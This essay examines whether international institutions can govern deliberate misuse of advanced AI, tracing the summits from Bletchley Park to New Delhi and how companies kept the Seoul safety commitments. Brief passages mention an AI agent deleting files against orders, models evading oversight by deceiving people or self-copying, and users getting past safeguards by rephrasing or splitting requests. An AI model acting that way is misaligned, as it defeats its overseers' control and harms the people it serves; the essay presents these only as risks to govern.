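# Can international institutions govern the misuse of advanced AI?

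## Why would AI that obeys its users need international limits?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) attempts to set common rules for the technology across borders. It works through treaties, United Nations bodies, agreements among regulators and meetings of governments, including a series of AI summits that began in 2023. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, search huge collections of records, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes them useful both to a hospital and to people attacking it.

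Misuse is harm that a person, company or government causes on purpose with an AI system that works as asked, whereas loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the wishes of those in charge of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts with advice from nominees of over 30 countries, makes much the same distinction. It classes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as "malicious use", and loss of control as a type of "malfunction". Its definition of loss of control is stricter, covering only scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The broader definition used here also includes cases such as an AI agent deleting its owner's files against orders.

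Misuse and loss of control can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says loss of control can be accidental or intentional, because people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. That would be misuse as well as a loss of control. Most misuse doesn't require losing control of the model, though, and a fraudster, for example, wants it to keep obeying.

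### What a technical success would leave undone

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that researchers often tie loss of control to misalignment. Much safety work therefore aims at alignment, a word with several meanings. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano gave one of the narrowest definitions, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A still counts as aligned even if H prefers oranges. The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

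He acknowledged that his definition of alignment covers only what the AI is aiming at and leaves open "the problem of figuring out which thing is right". He preferred to treat the two problems separately, partly because he thought many of the remaining questions were less urgent and would need quite different techniques.

Even if research on intent alignment succeeds completely, an aligned model will help an extortionist with extortion, and will ask sensible questions where the instructions are vague. Intent alignment is defined only in terms of the model and its user, so it doesn't cover the hospital whose records the extortionist wants to lock. Law and politics have to settle who may give a powerful model orders, what they may ask for, and what they owe to the people they harm, because no training method does.

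Commercial models refuse many harmful requests because their developers train them to put the company's rules above the user's wishes. But somebody still has to set limits for the developer, and for any government that can give the developer orders or build a model of its own.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned general AI would pose catastrophic risks, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to everyone who instructs it, including criminals. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle, because some approaches to alignment would not increase the risk of misuse. They recommend technical work, but put the most emphasis on good governance. Their argument concerns future systems that can act across many domains,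 and it rests more on plausibility than on evidence of past harm.

### National law and its limits

Attacking a hospital is a crime almost everywhere, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to protect even people inside the country that adopts it. People can use AI products across borders, and the effects of misuse cross borders too, so a country with strict rules for its own developers remains exposed to a model from a country with lax ones.

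Most AI developers are based in a few countries. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert body appointed by the UN Secretary-General, used computing power as a rough guide to where AI is developed. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and two countries had half of the largest data centres. Most people who might suffer from a model's misuse therefore live under governments with no authority over the company that made it. Those governments also had little part in AI diplomacy. The report found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven AI initiatives it sampled outside the UN. The countries that host developers have a reason to regulate lightly. Ho and colleagues point out that AI brings geopolitical advantages, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

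National law is weakest when a government is misusing AI. A government that uses AI against its critics can also pass a law permitting it, and it commands the police who would otherwise investigate.

There is a serious case for leaving misuse to companies and national governments. A company that runs its model as an online service can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account within minutes, which no treaty body could do. The plan against misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, centres on blocking malicious actors' access to dangerous capabilities. States have police, courts and prisons, which international bodies mostly lack. If a handful of countries host nearly all frontier companies, good laws in those countries could cover nearly all frontier models without a new institution. *The good, the not so good,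 and the ugly*, a commentary from the Brookings think tank on a leaked draft of the UN report, objected to making the UN Secretariat a superstructure over work already under way in other channels. That objection is to a single centre, and it leaves room for other kinds of cooperation.

A company's safeguards are more effective when it keeps control of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and people can remove the models' safeguards more easily and run them where no company monitors their use.

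National preparations are also patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a China-based organisation with contributors from several continents, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Better national law could close many of these gaps, so the finding does not by itself prove the need for an international body, but it does show that the protection national law offers today is incomplete. Better national law also does little for people whose own government misuses AI.

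### Six things an international body can do

"International governance" covers anything from publishing a report to imposing sanctions. At the end of 2023, the UN advisory body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, ranked seven functions by institutional "hardness", from horizon scanning at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. Ho and colleagues drew up a similar list. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by the Institute for Law & AI, found seven models among existing proposals, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Without research and benefit-sharing, these lists can be reduced to six powers, ranked from weakest to strongest.

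| Power | What the body does | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Publishes a shared assessment of the evidence | The UN's climate science panel |
| Agree principles | Brings governments to a common statement of aims | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Set standards | Turns aims into specific requirements | Safety rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization |
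| Monitor | Follows what members do, through reports and reviews | Peer reviews by the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering |
| Verify | Checks independently whether members keep their word | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Punish | Attaches a cost to a breach | Sanctions by the UN Security Council |

A body that monitors may depend on what governments choose to tell it, while a body that verifies can check for itself through inspection, measurement or access to records. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes verification as a foundation of enforcement because it independently confirms whether parties comply. Enforcement requires the power both to detect a breach and to impose consequences for it. Detecting breaches is technically hard with AI because a harmful use can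 look much like an ordinary one.

These functions are listed in order of power, which is not quite their order of difficulty. The interim report estimated that the UN could set up scientific assessment in 6 to 12 months and standard setting in 12 to 24. It allowed 24 to 36 months for negotiating norms and treaties, and more than 36 for monitoring, verification and enforcement.

A single body doesn't have to hold all six, either. The atomic energy agency carries out inspections but relies on the threat of Security Council action to back them up. States can enforce civil aviation standards by closing their airports to airlines that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force has no treaty behind it, but governments and banks follow its recommendations because ignoring them damages their reputation. The UN's final report offered such bodies as models. It did not recommend an international AI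 agency, but said that graver risks might one day require one with powers to verify and enforce.

### Treaties and voluntary commitments

A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union, that binds its parties under international law. It usually takes effect in stages. First, a government's representative signs the agreed text, which signals an intention to join. A state that has signed but not yet ratified does not have to carry out the treaty's terms, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

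Ratification, which comes after signature, is the state's consent to be bound, often given after a vote in its parliament. Even then the treaty may not be in force, because most treaties take effect only once a condition is met, typically a minimum number of ratifications. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to which states have a legal duty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. More than 170 states have ratified it, but nearly thirty years later several of the 44 had not, and it was still not in force.

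Treaties have two further limits that matter for AI. They generally bind only the states that join them, and most let a party leave after giving notice. Most also reach companies and individuals only indirectly, through laws that each state promises to pass and apply. If a state doesn't pass such a law, a company there can do what the treaty prohibits without breaking the law.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force. Governments make such promises in summit declarations, and companies make them in their own policies. The *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. Voluntary commitments are quicker to make than treaties and easier to revise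 as the technology changes, but governments and companies can break them without legal penalty when keeping them becomes expensive.

### Three test cases

In May 2024 the United Nations advisory body polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about harms that might grow substantially worse in the next 18 months. Of those polled, 75 per cent were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, 72 per cent about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and 65 per cent about states using AI in ways that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended. The poll measures opinion and is now old, but the first three categories are good test cases for any institution. In each, a state or non-state actor deliberately uses AI that obeys it, and it needs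 to be settled who could detect the act, who could order it stopped, and what would happen if the order were refused.

The first case is a criminal group attacking a hospital abroad. The group asks a model to find flaws in the hospital's patient records software, write code to exploit those flaws, and encrypt the files. Doctors can no longer see test results or drug doses, and the group demands payment. The attackers, the hospital, the model's developer and the computers running the model may be in four different countries. The developer might notice the attack if the group rents the model as an online service, but if the group has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can see or refuse its requests.

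In the second case, a government suppresses its own citizens. An interior ministry connects a model to street cameras, phone-location records and social media posts. It asks for the names of a protest's organisers, a map of their friends and colleagues, and a ranking of whom to arrest first. The model provides all three accurately. Every step may be legal under domestic law, and all of it can happen on the ministry's own computers, so no foreign police force has a victim or suspect in its territory.

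The third case is an army choosing targets. Its staff feed drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls into a model, which proposes people and buildings to strike. An officer may approve each target, perhaps with only seconds to look, or the system may select and attack targets by itself. The UN's advisory body wanted states to treat letting a system do both as a red line. The law of war allows attacks on military targets, so a limit would have to govern how an army chooses targets and how carefully it checks them, and the evidence of that would be a military secret. Some of the broadest work on AI governance also leaves this case out. The World Internet Conference excluded military uses from its assessment, and the advisory body wanted its proposed UN office for AI to focus on civilian uses.

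## How did the aims of the AI summits change from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

Since November 2023, governments have held four international AI summits, each in a different country and each ending with a statement for participants to sign. These statements are voluntary commitments, so the summits have mostly used the power to agree on principles, the second of the six powers an international body might hold. The wording of the statements is good evidence of what governments were willing to say jointly about deliberate misuse, and it changed a great deal in just over two years.

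### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the aim was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published by the news site Transformer, describes the event as a venue where politicians and the heads of frontier companies could tackle the technology's possible existential risks. Attendance was limited to 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS.

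Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government (2023) stressed that both the United States and China had agreed to it. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also agreed, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes misuse from loss of control, warning of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". The word "misuse" appears once more, where they encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, in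 particular to prevent misuse.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration encouraged companies to address the risks of AI but did not require them to. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to write policies at home, accepting that national approaches might differ. No government promised to ban or punish any use of AI. The signatories also did not specify who might misuse it. Their concerns clearly cover cyberattacks of the kind that could shut down a hospital, but they did not mention surveillance or military targeting.

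### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, which had a broader agenda than the first. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values to guide AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). Business executives and heads of international organisations attended alongside political leaders.

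At the Seoul summit, two groups of governments signed quite different texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published. All ten countries were wealthy, and they did not include China. The leaders backed cooperation between AI safety institutes and took note of a set of safety commitments by AI companies, but they did not mention misuse.

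The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a longer statement, which remains the most specific text any of the summits has produced on the subject. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park but did not sign this statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced it with the other Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

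The ministers' statement centres on the idea of a threshold, a level at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without added safeguards. To apply one, testers would have to define a dangerous capability, measure how much of it a model has, and judge what harm could follow in a realistic setting without safeguards. The ministers gave a clear example of misuse, in which a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. They also considered it a severe risk if a model could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They added that governments assessing a model might consider its foreseeable misuses and how well its safeguards withstand malicious attack.

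In discussing the weapons example, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, international human rights law, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

The ministers did not set a threshold, though. They left open how much help counts as "meaningful" and what would happen to a model that exceeded the threshold. They agreed to work with companies, academics and civil society on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put this plan first.

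The wording also leaves a gap in two of the three test cases. The ministers recognised a duty to establish frameworks for managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which excludes an interior ministry's private surveillance system or an army's targeting system. Their weapons example covers only misuse by non-state actors, not by governments.

### Paris, February 2025

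France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and changed its purpose. Caroli writes for CSIS that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and that France wanted investment in its own AI sector. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for the sector. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended. Caroli thinks the summit's size helped attract investors but made consensus much harder to reach.

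Sources differ slightly on how many signed. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 states, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs.

Signatories to the Paris statement prioritized wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. They launched a platform for public-interest AI and agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also discussed AI's energy use, which earlier summits had not discussed.

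The statement barely mentioned deliberate misuse any more. The only risk the signatories named was to "information integrity", which covers disinformation and so touches on one kind of misuse. They commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement said nothing about thresholds for severe risk, although ministers had hoped to have proposals on them ready by then. Caroli wrote that AI safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". This slightly exaggerates the change, since the word "safety" occurs four times, though two of those refer back to the earlier summits.

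The Paris signatories called for a global reflection on AI that would include respect for international humanitarian law (the law of war), which no other summit text mentions. A reflection binds nobody, and the statement does not mention weapons or targeting, but it is the closest any of the four summits came to addressing the case of the army choosing targets.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

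The two governments refused the same text and seem to have had nearly opposite complaints.

In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) explained why Britain had not signed the declaration. She wrote that the government agreed with much of it but found that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". She added that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and on cybersecurity. LBC reported in *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) that Downing Street had also said on the day that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security".

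Not everyone found this convincing. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggested more kindly that the refusal might show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park. The stated objection does fit the text, which has nothing on national security and little on how global governance would work. But the government did not apply the same standard a year later, when it signed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention national security either and has even less on global governance.

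The American position is harder to document because the United States declined to explain it, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English lawyers. The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and criticised European rules on privacy and online content. CSIS adds that American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but the New Delhi text, which the United States did sign, is consistent with it. That text does not mention inclusivity, diversity or gender equality, and its signatories twice promised to respect national sovereignty or national laws.

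Vance did talk about misuse by other governments. He said the United States would not work with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda", which Caroli took as a hint at China. The German broadcaster DW also quoted him as saying that a country buying cheap technology from such a regime was "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He therefore did raise the case of a government turning AI on its own citizens, but as a charge against a rival. China signed the summit's statement, while the United States did not.

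### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country and, unlike the earlier summits, did not require an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary by Alanoca and Okolo (2026), gives the recorded attendance as 600,000.

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, described three goals to Transformer. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as a provider of AI services to the world, and the summit would work towards wider access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for poorer countries. Seven working groups, called chakras, covered these subjects and others. Singh insisted that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park and that over two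 years "the worst has not come true".

Brazil and Japan led the working group on safety, called Safe and Trusted AI, which planned to produce a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems and a "global governance framework for AI". In the final text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the corresponding passage is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". It includes the collection of tools, labelled voluntary and non-binding, but not the governance framework.

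The embassy lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives a total of 91. The United States and Britain signed, along with China, Russia, Iran and Israel.

The declaration covers security in two short paragraphs. Its endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", of technical solutions and of policy frameworks that enable innovation. They did not acknowledge anywhere that someone might use AI to hurt people. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

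### What changed in the wording

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) observed that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". A count of the full text confirms this. The declaration also does not contain "misuse", "harm", "threat" or "safe".

| Final text | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Misuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | 2 |
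| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89, later 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", and leave out titles and headings. They are a crude measure, partly because the Seoul ministerial statement is roughly twice as long as the Paris or New Delhi texts, and one of its twenty uses of "safety" is in the phrase "social safety nets". "Misuse" was never common, and governments can discuss misuse without using the word, as the Seoul ministers did when they wrote about chemical weapons. Still, the fall from 18 or 22 mentions of risk to one and then none is too large for length to explain, and reading the passages gives the same result.

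The United States and China both signed at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi, but China signed neither Seoul text and the United States did not sign in Paris. The New Delhi text does not acknowledge intentional misuse, so the Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the five in which the two leading AI powers jointly did so.

### Did the focus narrow?

People who followed the summits disagree about whether their focus narrowed or widened. Those who think it narrowed say the summits dropped something urgent. They argue that very few governments can influence how companies build and release frontier models, and that a small meeting of those governments and the companies could agree on concrete steps. Transformer, which also makes this argument, says that only the United States and China can develop frontier models, and that the small groups at Bletchley Park and Seoul won real commitments, which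 nobody expected from New Delhi. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the other end of AI development. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, feared "dilution" and said that a good consultant would advise pushing one or two things instead of seven.

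The timing strengthens their case. Transformer reported that shortly before the New Delhi summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they could no longer rule out serious dangers from their newest models. Models were becoming more useful to people who wanted to do harm, while governments covered this less and less in their joint statements. Bologa attributes the change to economics, arguing that governments had come to treat AI as "an economic asset to win" and that the New Delhi declaration created no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Bletchley Park had not created such expectations either, since governments there only encouraged companies to be open.

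On the opposing view, Bletchley Park was the narrow summit, and rules that leave out most of the world have a weak claim to be global. A hundred people met there to discuss the most extreme dangers of a technology that most of the world could not yet afford to use. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the AI safety field had historically not done a good job of bringing poorer countries into the conversation. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed that mainstream discussion had not adequately included these countries' expertise or circumstances. For many of their governments, lack of access to AI was a more pressing problem than catastrophic risk.

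Spreading skills and resources may also protect people from misuse, even where nobody calls it security policy. A country with few trained engineers and little computing power will struggle to defend its hospitals against an attack.

The signatures support this view. The same three African states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Canada's list of signatories for Paris has seven African states and the African Union Commission, and the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi has twelve African states. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* found that the summit had certainly brought the "Majority World", meaning the countries where most people live, into the discussions, but said future declarations should deal with those countries' problems in more detail.

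The substance of the summits also changed. The Paris signatories dealt with labour markets, energy use and market concentration, and the New Delhi endorsers with affordable computing, scientific cooperation and retraining workers and officials.

But the first summits were less narrow than either camp suggests. The Bletchley signatories wrote about housing, employment, education, health, justice, bias and privacy, and about helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Seoul ministers gave separate sections to innovation and inclusivity, covering small businesses, energy consumption, workers' skills and the sharing of benefits. Their text had one of the broadest agendas of the series and was also the most precise about chemical and biological weapons. Nearly as many countries signed it as had signed at Bletchley Park. It is the best evidence against the idea that governments had to choose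 between addressing misuse and addressing wider social and economic questions.

Although the summits' aims widened in some ways, between Paris and New Delhi the governments dropped almost every reference to harm, including the kinds of harm that critics of Bletchley Park had wanted to add. All the earlier statements mention human rights, but New Delhi's doesn't. It also leaves out humanitarian law and disinformation, which were both in the Paris statement. These omissions don't benefit poorer countries, whose citizens have as much to fear as anyone from surveillance by their own government or from an army's mistakes.

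Alanoca and Okolo describe a different narrowing, in who got to speak. They welcomed the first summit in a developing country and its opening to the public, but criticised the influence of large companies and the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions. The dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel was held in the last session of the last day, in a far-off room. Alanoca and Okolo start from a concern with solidarity and power, but reach a conclusion close to Bologa's, that the summits have moved away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

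The summit texts covered more subjects over time and gave less attention to severe misuse, but the decline didn't result from the wider agenda. The hosts' aims are a likelier cause. France wanted investors and India wanted customers, and a declaration full of warnings would have helped neither. An American administration hostile to precautionary rules also took office between the Seoul and Paris summits. We can't tell from the texts how much each of these contributed. We also can't conclude that governments stopped worrying about misuse, since they may well prefer to discuss weapons and cyberattacks privately with their allies.

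Some of those who think the focus was lost want to split the work. In a 2025 paper, Velasco and her co-authors proposed a core track, in which the leading AI countries and companies would handle the safety of advanced AI, and a broader track on using the technology in the public interest. This would give misuse its own forum again, but it would also put the subject in the hands of the governments and companies with the most advanced models, which have the most to lose from limits on them. Such a group might act against criminals attacking a hospital, whom all its members want to stop, but it seems much less likely to restrain its own members' police or armies.

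### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' page *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the plan in New Delhi and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo, 2026).

On 12 August 2026, a month before safety returned to the diplomatic agenda elsewhere, the Swiss government set the direction for the 2027 Geneva summit, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI to drive prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings back the word "safe", which New Delhi had dropped, but neither refers to deliberate misuse. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also names Fabiola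 Gianotti as the government's delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and her tasks include recruiting senior participants and helping to launch any initiatives that come out of the meeting.

The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It will accept sponsorship, but sponsors are to have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. That rule answers part of the complaint about corporate influence in New Delhi, but it doesn't settle whether civil society will have a place in the main sessions. Alanoca and Okolo asked for such a place, and for financial help for participants who can't afford Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

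Swiss officials have hinted at a sharper agenda than the two priorities suggest. While preparing its bid to host, the Swiss Federal Council said that a summit would let it highlight international law and fundamental rights. In July 2026 the minister Albert Rösti spoke at a UN meeting in Geneva on behalf of some forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year. He called for governments to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted the summit to address the participation of developing countries, and said that AI governance had to work in practice. No summit declaration so far has mentioned surveillance, and adding it would need the agreement of governments including China, which has signed three of the declarations.

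Some Swiss politicians want more than a declaration from the summit. In a November 2026 column in *Parldigi direkt*, the member of parliament Andrey (2026) wrote that it must not end with just a nice group photo. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

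## Were the promises made at the summits kept?

The most detailed promises of the summit series came from companies. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

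The companies all made the same promises. Before releasing a frontier model, each would assess its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from theft. By the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, each would publish a safety framework explaining how it was keeping these promises.

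The promise about weights still allowed companies to release them deliberately, as open-weight models. The signatories agreed to share with "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, but no international body was responsible for collecting or judging the frameworks. The signatories also left "severe risks" undefined, so each company could decide which dangers to track.

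### How a threshold works

A threshold of this kind is half of an if-then rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how the rule should work. A company works out how a model could cause a disaster. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model is close to being able to do so, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold and the safeguards don't meet their standard, the company pauses development or release until they do.

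Meta's framework had an example close to the hospital case. One outcome Meta wanted to prevent was a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, for a purpose such as ransom. The network has fully updated software and requires a second proof of identity at login. Testers could build such a network and see how far the model gets.

Meta was less exact about its safeguards. It listed measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, but Stelling and colleagues found that it did not specify which ones applied at which level of capability. They also thought Meta's threshold was too high to catch some harmful capabilities. Many hospitals run old software, so a model well below the threshold might still be able to lock their records.

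The frameworks leave out the same two test cases as the Seoul ministers' statement. Most of the 12 frameworks in the study covered two to four kinds of risk, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies have sometimes set their own limits on surveillance and military use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the index also found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses, and the Seoul commitments did not prohibit this.

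### Who met the Paris deadline?

The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit that monitors AI companies, published a Seoul Commitment Tracker just after the deadline. It graded the 16 original signatories on whether they had publicly fulfilled each component of the promise, and found that ten had not. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The ITU summarised the results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. That is generous to the top group, since the Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

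A few more frameworks appeared during 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which gives the position of all 20 signatories around the end of that year.

| Position | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
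| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures. By its count, eight of the twenty signatories failed, including all three Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework.

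It is easier to check whether a company published a framework than to measure what the framework commits it to. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure these commitments in the 12 published frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and scored every framework on each, from 0 to 100 per cent. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have committed to much more than they did.

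No company scored above 40 per cent on safeguards against misuse. Only OpenAI and G42 described any way for outsiders to verify these safeguards, and both kept it optional. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which were much less demanding than the rules for a nuclear plant. They also cover only what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

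There is some evidence that companies keep promises better when they belong to a group that works on them together. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a set of American pledges separate from the summit promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. The gap could be due to the technical guidance the association publishes on meeting such commitments, or to its members being among the richest companies in the field.

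### Missed deadlines and weaker promises

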